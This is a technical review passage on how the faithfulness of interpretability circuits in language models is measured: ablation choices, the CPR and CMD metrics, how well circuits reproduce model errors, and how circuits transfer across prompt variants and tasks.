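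A mean can also hide that a circuit combines two mechanisms. Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using an even mixture of addition and entity-binding prompts. Its faithfulness on addition was 0.92, the same as that of a circuit found on addition alone. On entity binding it was 0.70, compared with 0.60 for a circuit found on entity binding alone. The two separate circuits transfer poorly to each other's tasks, which suggests that the model doesn't use one mechanism for both. The mixed circuit contained parts of each: 28% of its edges were in both separate circuits, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, 15% only in the addition circuit, and 2% in neither. A high score on a varied set of prompts is therefore weak evidence that the model handles them all in the same way.

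### One circuit, many scores

Miller and colleagues' main finding is that a circuit's score depends heavily on how researchers carry out the ablation. They list six choices:

- how finely to divide the model;
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths;
- what values to substitute;
- whether to treat token positions separately;
- whether to corrupt a clean run or restore a corrupted one;
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it.

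They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all the same choices.

They then varied the choices on the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had used mean ablation on whole heads and kept each circuit head only at the token positions where it was supposed to act. Ablating edges instead of heads raised the score substantially. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, but the difference was statistically significant only when they ablated heads. Ignoring token positions and ablating the heads outside the circuit at every position also lowered the score. Averaging over a larger reference set of prompts raised it.

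Combining edge ablation with specific token positions most closely matches the circuit that Wang and colleagues described, and it gave a median well over 100%. If they had got that result instead of 87%, they might have kept looking for components that oppose the right name.

With the method held fixed, the score was also consistently higher on prompts where the giver's name comes first than on those where the recipient's does. Swapping the names' order is about as small a change in wording as possible.

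Miller and colleagues found similar sensitivity in two other published circuits. One, from a four-layer model without MLP blocks, completes a Python function's documentation by naming the next argument. The researchers who studied it had tested it with resample ablation of heads. Under edge ablation, the circuit did much better with averages than with resampled values, so a different ablation method could have raised or lowered their trust in it.

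The other circuit, in Pythia 2.8B, recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. With resample ablation, it named the right sport 0% of the time, as did the model with everything ablated. The replacement activations came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, so they carried a wrong answer. When Miller and colleagues ablated the whole model with average activations instead, accuracy was about 33%, the level of guessing. The researchers who published this circuit were looking for where the model recalls the fact and did not claim the circuit was complete, so the 0% doesn't refute them.

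To test whether there is a single correct ablation, Miller and colleagues used tiny transformers compiled from programs, so that the true algorithm is known. One of these models reads a string and outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". An edge from its input to an attention head carries only information about position, which is the same for every string. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the edge must be in the circuit, but resample ablation replaces it with an identical copy, so the edge can be left out. An earlier study tested three search methods based on resample ablation against a "true" circuit that included the edge, and all three appeared to fail. When Miller and colleagues removed the edge from the "true" circuit, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

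They conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is defined only once the researcher has chosen an ablation and a metric. This applies to IOI too. They suggest zero ablation if the circuit should include whatever makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation if it should explain only which name the model picks.

The way a circuit is defined can still guide some of these choices. Miller and colleagues say that researchers who describe a circuit by its edges should test it by ablating edges, and that a circuit tied to token positions should be tested at those positions. Choosing a method is harder in studies of generalisation, which need to use the same one across prompts that may differ in length or structure. A token position in one sentence template may have no counterpart in another.

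### Edge-level and source-level evaluation

Whether researchers test edges or heads determines which circuit they are testing. To test edges, Hanna and colleagues hold those outside the circuit at their values on the corrupted prompt. The input to each component v in the clean run is then a sum over all earlier components u:

input to v = Σ [ i·z(u) + (1 − i)·z′(u) ]

Here i is 1 if the edge from u to v is in the circuit and 0 if it is not, z′(u) is u's output on the corrupted prompt, and z(u) is u's output in the current run. z(u) may be partly corrupted, because u may have received corrupted inputs. The run is an ordinary clean run if the circuit includes every edge, and a corrupted run if it includes none. Hanna and colleagues represent GPT-2 small as a graph with 32,491 edges and look for circuits that keep 1–2% of them.

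This is edge-level evaluation. In source-level evaluation, a component in the circuit sends its current output to every later component, whether or not the circuit includes those connections.

Suppose a circuit has two heads, A and B, in which A feeds B and B feeds the output. In the full model, A also writes directly to the output, but the circuit leaves that edge out. As before, the model scores 3.0 and the empty circuit 0.2. If the circuit scores 2.1 with only its own edges intact, its edge-level faithfulness is 1.9/2.8 ≈ 0.68. Source-level evaluation also includes A's direct connection, so it scores a larger circuit than the one the researcher has drawn. If that connection adds another 0.6, faithfulness rises to 2.5/2.8 ≈ 0.89.

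Extra connections don't always raise a score. For the IOI circuit, Miller and colleagues obtained higher scores by ablating edges than by ablating heads, which suggests that the connections missing from the circuit, on balance, reduced the model's preference for the right name. Whether the extra connections raise or lower the score, the source-level score doesn't test the edges that the researcher selected.

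A similar leak occurs when researchers restore a circuit's clean activations in a corrupted run. Miller and colleagues point out that the clean signal can then travel along edges outside the circuit. If researchers instead run the clean prompt and corrupt every edge outside the circuit, the clean signal can reach the output only through the circuit.

### Scoring a whole range of circuit sizes

Most search methods rank a model's edges by importance, and the researcher decides how many to keep. A single faithfulness score depends on that number as well as on the quality of the ranking, so Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and summarise the resulting curve.

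They argue that researchers had used the word "faithfulness" for two different aims: finding the components that help a model perform a task, and finding all the components that affect its performance, for better or worse. MIB has a summary score for each. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line at F = 1, and lower is better. With k as the proportion of edges kept:

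CPR = ∫ F(k) dk  and  CMD = ∫ |1 − F(k)| dk, for k from 0 to 1

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark. It recommends CPR for finding circuits that make the model perform well, and CMD for explaining the whole algorithm behind a behaviour, including an unwanted one.

Mueller and colleagues approximate each area by joining the ten measured points with straight lines. Because k runs evenly from 0 to 1, the interval between 50% and 100% of the edges makes up half of the range, and the interval between 20% and 50% another 30%, so small circuits, the ones people try to interpret, have little effect on the score. A method whose circuits have a faithfulness of 0 up to 5% of the edges and 1 from 10% upwards has a CMD of 0.074. One with a faithfulness of 0.9 at every size from 0.1% to 50% has a CMD of 0.075. The two methods would rank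 about equally on the benchmark, although only the second produces a usable small circuit.

The scores for random rankings show the same weighting. Their CPR is mostly near 0.25 and their CMD near 0.75, the values a ranking gets if circuits with up to half the edges recover nothing and only the full model reaches 1.

In the benchmark, circuits of edges did much better than circuits of whole components. To compare their sizes, Mueller and colleagues count a component as all of its outgoing edges, so each component adds a lot to a circuit's size. On IOI in GPT-2 small, a method called EAP-IG had a CMD of 0.03 when it ranked edges, while its counterpart for whole components had a CMD of 0.27. EAP-IG uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each edge without running the model once per edge.

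Patching every edge exactly sometimes did worse than estimating. It had the best CMD on IOI in GPT-2 small (0.02), but scored 0.49 in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, where EAP-IG scored 0.02. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow, which may account for some of the difference. They also note that exact patching measures each edge alone, so it may not predict what happens when a faithfulness test ablates many edges together.

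Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, object that a method can score worse on CMD because it correctly detects a strong opposing component. For CMD, researchers rank edges by the size of their effects and ignore the sign, so the method will put that component in the circuit early, which lowers the circuit's faithfulness and raises its CMD.

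For example, suppose the four components of an invented model contribute 2, −1.8, 1.5 and 1.3 to the logit difference, for a total of 3, and the empty circuit scores 0. A method that correctly ranks the components by absolute size adds them in that order, so its circuits have faithfulness scores of 0.67, 0.07, 0.57 and 1. A method that wrongly ranks the negative component last produces circuits with scores of 0.67, 1.17, 1.60 and 1. The distances from 1 add up to 1.7 for the correct ranking and 1.1 for the mistaken one, so the mistaken ranking is rated better.

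The objection is sound, but it doesn't make CPR a better test of whether a circuit resembles the model. Leaving out opposing components raises a circuit's CPR, with no upper limit. Edin and colleagues' method had a CPR of 3.54 on IOI in Gemma-2 2B, so its circuits, averaged over all sizes, added about three and a half times as much to the logit difference as the full model's components do. The method had the best average CPR, 2.13 against 1.56 for the closest version of EAP-IG, but did only about as well as EAP-IG on CMD. Edin and colleagues suggest that its advantage is in distinguishing helpful components from opposing ones, which CMD doesn't measure.

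CMD remains in use. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), for example, compares methods by their CMD on the benchmark. The faithfulness curve is more useful than either summary for judging whether a circuit behaves like the model on new prompts, because it shows the sizes at which the circuit falls short or overshoots. MIB's own test of generalisation is modest. For IOI, the private test set has names and objects that are absent from the public data, but the task is the same.

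### Whether a circuit reproduces the model's mistakes

In the ten-prompt example above, the circuit gets one prompt right that the model gets wrong, and this turns out to be typical. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) asked whether circuits give the same answers as the model when the model is wrong.

For each prompt, they fixed a set of candidate answers and recorded which one the full model scored highest and which one the circuit scored highest. They then calculated how often the two answers matched, separately for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. When the model is wrong, the circuit matches only if it gives the same wrong answer. IOI has only two candidates, so a circuit that fails to reproduce an error gives the right name instead.

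GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 IOI test prompts. Zhang and colleagues scored the circuits on all 884 errors and on a sample of 10,000 correct prompts, weighting the results to match the full set. They also used the Python documentation task, in which the model chooses among 14 argument names. The model was wrong on 3,536 of 10,000 prompts in that task.

They tested circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand and circuits from three automated methods: EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge Pruning. ACDC goes through the edges one at a time and removes those that barely affect the model's output distribution. Edge Pruning, which they ran only on IOI, learns by gradient descent which edges to keep. The table gives the results under mean ablation, with F calculated by the formula above.

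| Task and circuit | Size | F | Agreement where the model is right | Agreement where the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, by hand | 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| IOI, ACDC | 402 edges | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| IOI, EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| IOI, Edge Pruning | 256–268 edges | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |
| Documentation, by hand | 8 heads | 1.017 | 77.1% | 35.8% |
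| Documentation, ACDC (smaller) | 52 edges | 0.990 | 74.8% | 37.2% |
| Documentation, ACDC (larger) | 129 edges | 0.729 | 67.7% | 53.3% |
| Documentation, EAP-IG | 500 edges | 0.651 | 65.6% | 69.4% |

The hand-built IOI circuit has a faithfulness of 0.956, which is excellent by the usual standard, and it agrees with the model on 99.5% of the prompts that the model gets right. But it reproduces only 15.2% of the model's errors. Faithfulness can still be high because errors make up less than 1% of the prompts. Even if the circuit's logit difference were 3 points too high on every error, the mean logit difference would move by less than 0.03. The circuit that reproduced the most IOI errors, 41.7%, needed 6,498 edges, about a fifth of the 32,491 that Hanna and colleagues count in GPT-2 small.

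Of the four circuits on the documentation task, the one with the highest faithfulness score F reproduced the fewest of the model's errors, and the one with the lowest F reproduced the most. Choosing by faithfulness would therefore have selected the circuit that explains the model's mistakes worst. The larger circuits weren't better in every respect, though, because they agreed less often with the model's correct answers.

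The type of ablation also affected these results. With resample ablation, the hand-built IOI circuit's faithfulness fell from 0.956 to 0.644, and the circuit reproduced more of the model's errors (40.6%) but fewer of its correct answers (91.2%). On the documentation task, resampling narrowed the gap between agreement on correct answers and agreement on errors from 41 to 8 percentage points, mainly because the hand-built circuit stopped matching the model's correct answers.

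Zhang and colleagues considered several benign explanations. All three automated methods tried to match the model's output distribution without reference to the correct answer, so they were not searching specifically for circuits that get the answer right. A shortage of errors in the search data may partly explain the result on IOI, but on a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, 38.4% of the examples used to find circuits in Gemma-2 2B were errors. With 1% of the edges, the circuit for these questions kept 80.3% of the model's correct choices and 54.4% of its wrong ones. Its CMD across all sizes was 0.055, which does not reflect this difference.

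A more serious possibility is that when the model errs, its wrong answer leads by only a small margin, so any small disturbance from the ablation may flip the choice. Zhang and colleagues tested this by pairing each error with a prompt the model answered correctly, choosing prompts where the margin between its top two candidates was within 0.1 of the margin for the error.

The matching removed some of the gaps. On the hard science questions in Llama-3.1 8B, with 2% of the edges, agreement on correct prompts was 80.0% overall but only 46.7% on the matched ones, below the 54.9% for errors. In Gemma-2 2B, gaps of 15 to 21 percentage points remained on the easier science questions at circuit sizes of 5–20%. On IOI, every gap remained. The hand-built circuit under mean ablation agreed with the model on 94.9% of the matched correct prompts and 14.8% of the matched errors. This circuit flips close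 decisions almost entirely towards the right name, whereas an ablation that only added noise would flip them in both directions, so the circuit must lack something that pushes the model towards the wrong name.

Several attempts to improve error agreement had side effects. When Zhang and colleagues ran ACDC on IOI with half of the weight on the errors, error agreement rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct prompts fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. At the test set's error rate, the circuit then reproduces about 245 more of the model's errors per 100,000 prompts, but more than 7,000 fewer of its correct answers. Substituting activations from prompts that the model gets wrong also improved error agreement, but adding a constant to the logit of the repeated name improved it at least as much, so a circuit can reproduce more errors without containing more of what causes them.

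Restoring omitted heads worked better. Zhang and colleagues searched for heads to add to the hand-built IOI circuit at particular token positions, rewarding additions that reproduced errors and penalising any that reduced agreement on correct prompts too much. On 26,000 new prompts with 225 errors, the 63 additions they chose raised error agreement from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered agreement on correct prompts from 99.34% to 98.93%.

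Random additions with the same structure reached at most 41.3%, and a constant shift towards the repeated name, set to lose the same number of correct answers, reached 20.4%. The improvement therefore depends on which heads Zhang and colleagues restored. Restoring them made the circuit much larger, and in a further check on 5,200 prompts, the loss on correct prompts was 0.85 points, above the 0.5-point limit they had set. All the prompts followed the standard IOI templates, so the restored heads may not recover the model's errors on other wordings.

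Zhang and colleagues then traced how the additions produced the 137 extra errors. In most cases, the restored heads changed the signal from the S-inhibition heads, which normally steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Inserting only this changed signal into the original circuit produced the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts. Part of the change came from the object in the sentence, even though what someone gives has no bearing on who receives it. When Zhang and colleagues gave the restored heads the information they would have received if the object had been "a snack" instead of, say, "a bone", the circuit returned to the right name on 107 prompts. Holding the S-inhibition outputs at their earlier values removed 68 of those corrections.

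## Moving a circuit to new prompts of the same task

If a circuit has a faithfulness of 0.9 on the prompt variant where researchers found it and 0.5 on another, the model may handle the second variant with a different mechanism. Or the second variant may be harder to capture with a small circuit, in which case a circuit found there would do no better.

### The transfer shortfall

Rai and colleagues tell these cases apart by searching for a circuit on each variant. The transfer shortfall from variant i to variant j compares the two circuits on j's test prompts:

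shortfall(i → j) = F(circuit from j, on j) − F(circuit from i, on j)

Both faithfulness scores have the same denominator, so two circuits that perform equally well on a variant get the same score, however difficult the variant is. But a small denominator magnifies any difference in the circuits' performance.

In one set of entity-binding variants, the prompts list eight boxes and differ only in which box the question is about. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit found on questions about the first box scored 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The eighth-box circuit scored 0.93 there, so the shortfall is 0.66. The first-box circuit scored 0.80 on its own prompts, which means that its score fell by only 0.53 when it moved. (The text of the paper describes the change as a fall from 0.93 to 0.27, but the full results show that 0.93 belongs to the eighth-box circuit.)

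In the other direction, the eighth-box circuit scored 1.22 on first-box questions, compared with 0.80 for the first-box circuit, a shortfall of −0.42. Rai and colleagues count any negative shortfall as successful transfer, even if the circuit scores higher than the model.

### How large a shortfall has to be

Some shortfall will appear by chance, because faithfulness depends on which test prompts researchers use. Rai and colleagues estimate this effect with a noise floor. They take a variant's 200 test prompts, draw two random samples from them with replacement, score the variant's own circuit on each, and record the difference. They repeat this 2,000 times and set the floor at the 95th percentile of the differences. They count a transfer as a failure only if the shortfall exceeds the larger of the two variants' floors.

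The median floor was 0.056, but the floors ranged from 0.013 on an addition variant to 0.219 on an entity-binding variant. A shortfall of 0.1 would therefore be clear evidence on the addition variant but could easily be chance on the entity-binding one. Rai and colleagues excluded one pair of variants because a floor of about 1.22 made it untestable. In that pair, Qwen barely outscored the empty circuit on the variant that labels the boxes by colour.

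The floor holds the circuit fixed, so it doesn't capture how the circuit itself would vary if the search used other prompts. When Rai and colleagues searched on two separate halves of the same variant, the resulting circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.58, compared with 0.026 for two random circuits of the same size. To find out how much this variation affects a transfer score, researchers would need to repeat the search several times and score every resulting circuit on the new variant.

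Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, repeated their searches in this way, but compared the circuits on the original task. They looked for circuits that determine whether a model continues a sentence with a person or a thing. For example, "The victim was examined by the" calls for a person, and "The victim was blinded by the" for a thing. In each of four models, they ran the search on three samples of prompts. The three circuits reached the same faithfulness at the same size and had Jaccard indices between 0.8 and 1. These circuits are much more stable than Rai and colleagues', which had an index of 0.58, perhaps because all the animacy prompts follow one template and Punzo and colleagues kept only those on which the model clearly made the right distinction.

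A further test compared each circuit with random sets of edges of the same size. At the size where the circuit first reached a faithfulness of 0.85, its score was 0.86 to 0.94 higher than that of the random edges, so the random edges recovered almost nothing. Removing random edges also did far less damage than removing the circuit.

A transfer test needs the same random-edge control on the new variant, because the score achievable with a given number of intact edges may differ between variants. If random edges scored 0.3 on the new variant, a transferred circuit's score of 0.4 would be weak evidence of transfer. Random edges are also a weak baseline. Rai and colleagues' entity-binding circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.50 on IOI, so a score of about 0.5 on an IOI variant isn't good evidence that a circuit is specific to IOI.

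Passing these controls doesn't guarantee transfer. Punzo and colleagues report that their circuits were stable but carried over only unevenly to related animacy tasks.

### The IOI circuit on prompts with repeated names

Nainani and colleagues tested the IOI circuit on two prompt variants where discarding repeated names should fail. The first inserts "Mary was happy", so both names are repeated. The second also inserts "Mary sat on a bench", so "Mary" occurs three times and "John" twice. A circuit that suppressed the most repeated name would then answer "John".

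The table gives the mean logit differences on 200 prompts of each kind. The ratios divide the circuit's logit difference by the model's, without subtracting the empty circuit's. Nainani and colleagues built an extended circuit for each variant after finding out what went wrong with the original.

| Prompts | Model | Original circuit | Ratio | Extended circuit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" once | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 | – | – |
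| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 | 1.62 | 0.77 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 | 0.97 | 0.79 |

GPT-2 small performs worse on the variants. Its odds for "Mary" over "John" fall from about 33 to 1 on the original prompts to about 3 to 1 when "Mary" occurs three times. The original circuit's performance hardly changes. It is much better than the model's, even though the circuit should be unable to solve these prompts.

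Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way the test ablates everything outside the circuit. Wang and colleagues had included each head in the circuit only at particular token positions. The duplicate token and induction heads are included only at the second "John", since no other name repeats in the original prompts. On the new prompts, these heads would also respond to the second "Mary", but the test replaces that response with an average. The circuit therefore receives only the signal that "John" is repeated. Its S-inhibition heads steer the name mover heads away from "John", so "Mary" gets the higher logit. Nainani and colleagues call this S2 hacking, after the label S2 for the second mention of the subject.

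The attention patterns support this explanation. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "Mary" and the second "John", but in the circuit it gives "John" more than twice as much attention. One duplicate token head and two induction heads change in the same way. Two other S-inhibition heads, 7.3 and 7.9, attend much more to "John" even in the full model, which may be why GPT-2 small still usually answers correctly.

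The overshoot revealed the problem here only because the model's own logit difference had fallen. If the model had also scored about 3 on these prompts, the circuit's faithfulness would have been close to 1, and the score would not have shown that the ablation was supplying the answer. Before accepting a high transfer score, researchers should check whether the ablation removes signals that would have counted against the right answer on the new prompts.

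Another result from Rai and colleagues fits this account. One of their IOI variants makes almost the same change, inserting "Mary was talking on the phone", but their circuits consist of edges between whole components, without token positions, so a head in the circuit can respond to both names. Their standard IOI circuits scored 0.61 on this variant in GPT-2 small, 0.83 in Llama and 0.85 in Qwen. These scores were slightly below those on the standard prompts, and none of the circuits overshot the model. Rai and colleagues also used a different search method and type of ablation from Nainani and colleagues, so token positions may not be the only reason the results differ.

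Nainani and colleagues built the extended circuits by restoring the paths that carry information from the extra mentions of "Mary" to the heads that detect repetition. This added 10 edges to the original 110 for the first variant and 20 for the second. They also repeated Wang and colleagues' search on the variants and found the same 26 heads with the same functions. They conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well.

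That conclusion is about the circuit's parts, which the model does seem to reuse. The published circuit still fails as a working explanation of the variants. The scores alone don't strongly favour the extended circuit on the first variant, because it falls 0.50 short of the model's logit difference while the original exceeds it by 0.60. The effect of name order is better evidence for the extended circuit. The model's logit difference on this variant is 2.83 when "Mary" comes first and 1.20 when "John" does. The extended circuit gives 2.49 and 0.93, so it reproduces the model's weaker performance when "John" comes first, which the average score doesn't show.

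### Thirty-two variants of four tasks

The 136 pairs that Rai and colleagues tested came from 32 variants of four tasks. The seven IOI variants change the number of people, the order of the names or the voice of the verb, add a filler sentence, or replace the names with labels such as "Person X". The 17 entity-binding variants change the number of boxes, the box in question, the punctuation or the labels. Five variants reword or lengthen an addition problem, and three change the pattern in a repeated list that the model must continue.

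For each variant, Rai and colleagues used 600 prompts to rank the edges with EAP-IG, the gradient-based estimate of each edge's effect, and kept the top 5%. They compared only variants that differ in one respect. The results varied a great deal between tasks:

| Task | Pairs | Both directions transfer | One direction | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
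| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for about three-quarters of the pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task. Of the 35 other pairs, 15 transferred in both directions, 16 in one and 4 in neither. Pairs also share circuits. Eight variants that ask about different boxes make 28 pairs per model, so one unusual circuit affects seven of them.

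The counts also don't distinguish large failures from small ones. In the addition task, no shortfall was much larger than 0.03, but two pairs count as one-way because the noise floors are so low. The first and eighth boxes, with a shortfall of 0.66, also count as a one-way pair.

The first-box circuit's shortfall was between 0.05 and 0.30 on boxes two to seven, then jumped to 0.66 on the eighth, so it doesn't build up gradually with distance. The eighth box is the last one the prompt mentions before the question, so the model may treat it differently from the others. All three entity-binding pairs in which neither circuit transferred also involve the eighth box.

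Some of the seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred are borderline, which weakens the evidence for separate mechanisms. In three, one of the two shortfalls exceeded the floor by 0.02 or less. In a fourth, the eighth-box circuit scored 0.96 on third-box questions. This counts as a failure only because the third-box circuit scored 1.08, even though 0.96 is closer to the model's own score.

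The remaining three pairs are more convincing. One compares the first and eighth boxes in Llama, with shortfalls of 0.39 and 0.18. The other two compare names with "Person X" labels, in GPT-2 small and in Llama. In GPT-2 small, the shortfalls were 0.27 and 0.13, and both were close to 0.3 when Rai and colleagues patched each edge directly instead of estimating its effect. The transferred circuits still recovered more than half of the model's logit difference. The labels also change the end of the prompt from "gave a drink to" to "gave a drink to Person", so the two variants differ in more than subject matter.

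### What one-way transfer can mean

One variant's mechanism may contain the other's or, as Rai and colleagues also suggest, the two may be distinct but partly overlap.

In some pairs, one circuit appears to contain the other. In Llama, the circuit for IOI prompts with three people scored 0.98 both on those prompts and on prompts with two people. The circuit for two-person prompts scored 0.90 on its own prompts but only 0.57 on prompts with three people. A mechanism that tracks three people could plausibly handle two as well.

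Edge overlap can't confirm this, because every circuit in the study has 5% of the model's edges. One circuit can't contain another of equal size unless the two are identical, even if one mechanism contains the other. A better test would be to shrink each circuit to the smallest size that still works on its own variant, then check whether the smaller circuit lies inside the larger.

A third possibility is that one of the two searches went badly. In Qwen, the circuit for entity-binding prompts with three boxes scored only 0.41 on its own variant. The circuits for the variants with two, four, five, six, seven and eight boxes scored between 0.82 and 1.55 on the three-box prompts, so they all count as transferring to that variant. The three-box circuit fell at least 0.26 short on each of the other six variants. The simplest explanation for these six one-way pairs is that the search on the three-box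 prompts missed important edges.

A better search for circuits can change whether they transfer. Rai and colleagues found one circuit in GPT-2 small using the standard IOI prompts and another using IOI prompts with a filler sentence. When they estimated the edges' effects, only one circuit transferred to the other variant. When they patched every edge directly, both circuits scored between 0.92 and 0.95 on both variants.

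Overshooting can also produce one-way transfer. Qwen's circuit for eight boxes scored 1.98 on prompts with two boxes, where the two-box circuit scored 1.11. Under Rai and colleagues' rule, this is a successful transfer, although the circuit adds almost twice as much to the logit difference as the full model's components do. By the same rule, Nainani and colleagues' original IOI circuit would transfer to the prompts that name Mary three times, even though it solves them only because of the ablation. Comparing each score's distance from 1 would avoid this problem. The eight-box circuit is 0.98 away and the two-box circuit is 0.11 away, so the transfer would count as a failure.

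### One circuit for two mechanisms

If a circuit fails on a new variant of the task, searching again with both sets of prompts may produce a circuit that works on both. That would be little evidence that the model uses one mechanism for both, because the search can merge two mechanisms into one circuit, as it did when Rai and colleagues mixed addition with entity binding.

The same happened in GPT-2 small with IOI and sequence completion. The sequence-completion circuit scored −0.47 on IOI, and the IOI circuit scored 0.24 on sequence completion. A circuit of the same size from an even mixture of the two tasks' prompts scored 0.63 on both, at least as well as the separate circuits on their own tasks (0.63 on IOI and 0.60 on sequence completion). When IOI made up 30% of the prompts, the mixed circuit reached 88% of the IOI circuit's score on IOI, and at 40% it matched that score.

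The pattern held for all ten combinations of task and model that Rai and colleagues tested with EAP-IG. Every mixed circuit scored at least 0.46 on both of its tasks, while the separate circuits scored below 0.30 in 13 of the 20 tests on each other's tasks. Nearly all the edges in the mixed circuits came from one or both of the separate circuits.

Rai and colleagues found exceptions when they used a cruder gradient estimate. In Llama, a circuit from a mixture of addition and entity binding then scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding, so it was in effect a circuit for addition alone. They therefore claim only that mechanisms can merge without this being detectable from faithfulness scores.

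The same could happen with two variants of one task. The only way to tell whether the model uses separate mechanisms for them is to search for a circuit on each variant separately, then test each circuit on the other variant.

This requires researchers to know in advance which prompts to separate. Rai and colleagues tried to avoid this by grouping the prompts automatically. They estimated how much each edge mattered on each prompt, clustered prompts with similar patterns, and searched for a circuit in each cluster. In all seven pairs of variants where circuits didn't transfer in either direction, the clusters largely separated the two variants. In four of the seven, the circuits from the clusters were also clearly split, each working on a different variant. Random groupings produced such a split in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, the clusters were no more consistently structured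 than random groupings. The method can therefore help researchers decide where to look for separate mechanisms, but it can't yet show that a variant lacks them.

### Paraphrases

Paraphrases are usually a milder test than these variants, because they change only the wording of the prompt and keep its content. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) assembled 100 prompts for each of twelve tasks, with five paraphrases of each prompt. They had a language model draft the templates, then checked them by hand and with a program. Every paraphrase had to end in the same token as the original, mention the key word or name the same number of times, and avoid words that would give away the answer. These rules exclude both an extra mention of "Mary" and the change from "to" to "Person" at the end of the prompt, so paraphrases of this kind could not have exposed S2 hacking.

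They then computed the gradient for each wording, which shows how a small change to each of the model's weights would affect its performance on that prompt. If two wordings use the same mechanism, their gradients should be similar. For each task, they divided the average distance between the gradients of paraphrases of one prompt by the average distance between the gradients of different prompts. In GPT-2 small, the ratio was 0.13 for a simple choice between "is" and "are", 0.21 for naming the country of a capital city, 0.57 for IOI, and 0.81 for a task about the colours of objects. On the last task, rewording a prompt changed the gradient almost as much as moving to a different prompt.

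A second measure was how consistently each weight's gradient kept the same sign across the five paraphrases. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and random signs would give 0.375. The average was 0.76 for "is" and "are", 0.62 for IOI and 0.54 for the colours task.

These differences are partly due to how much the paraphrases change the prompt. The paraphrases for "is" and "are" put the original sentence, unchanged, inside a longer one ("The novel records that ..."), while those for IOI rearrange the sentence. The amount of change can't fully explain the differences, since the colours task had the least agreement even though many of its paraphrases only reorder the list of objects or change the punctuation.

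Zhang, Zhao and colleagues rank a model's components by the gradients, averaged over paraphrases, without using corrupted prompts. On IOI, the ten highest-ranked heads all belong to Wang and colleagues' circuit, so the most important heads don't seem to depend on one exact wording. But if two wordings used different mechanisms, averaging would combine them in one ranking, just as searching on a mixture would combine them in one circuit. Similar gradients also don't show that a circuit found on one wording works on another.

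Rai and colleagues tested whether circuits carry over to new prompts of the same task, and the results depended on the task. In Llama, they found separate circuits for "What is the addition of 20 and 40?", "What is the sum of 20 and 40?" and "How much is 20 plus 40?", and every circuit scored between 0.96 and 1.03 on the other two phrasings. In GPT-2 small, reversing the order of the names in the opening clause of an IOI prompt made a large difference. The circuit for prompts that mention the recipient first scored 0.52 on prompts that mention the giver first, compared with 0.85 for the giver-first circuit. When they patched every edge directly, the gap widened to 0.54 against 0.94.

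## Moving a circuit to a different task: shared parts and shared function

A circuit that works across different wordings of one task may still explain little about the rest of the model. If the model used a separate mechanism for each task, a complete set of circuits would be as hard to understand as the model itself. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) raise this worry in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* and ask whether models use the same parts for different tasks. Researchers test this by counting the parts that two circuits share or by running one task's circuit on the other task.

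### Overlap and cross-task faithfulness

Overlap usually means the Jaccard index, which is the number of parts (heads, neurons or edges) that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits can contain the same ten heads but connect them differently, so their head overlap can be 1 while their edge overlap is close to 0.

The index also depends on the circuits' sizes. If one circuit has 10 edges and another has 40, the index can't exceed 10/40 = 0.25, even when the larger circuit contains the smaller. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, also report the intersection over minimum, which divides by the size of the smaller circuit and would be 1 when the larger contains the smaller. Large circuits also overlap more by chance. Two random sets that each contain a tenth of a model's parts have an expected index of about 0.05, and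 two random halves have one of about 0.33.

Cross-task faithfulness compares what the circuits do. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, write it as F(A, B), the usual faithfulness score for task B's circuit, measured on task A's prompts. Only the list of edges comes from task B, while the clean and corrupted activations all come from task A. They calculate the faithfulness ratio for each pair of prompts and then average the ratios, so a few pairs with very small denominators can distort the result.

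F(A, A) is the faithfulness of A's own circuit on task A. The normalised score F(A, B)/F(A, A) is 1 when B's circuit does as well on task A as A's own. The transfer shortfall is the difference between the same two scores.

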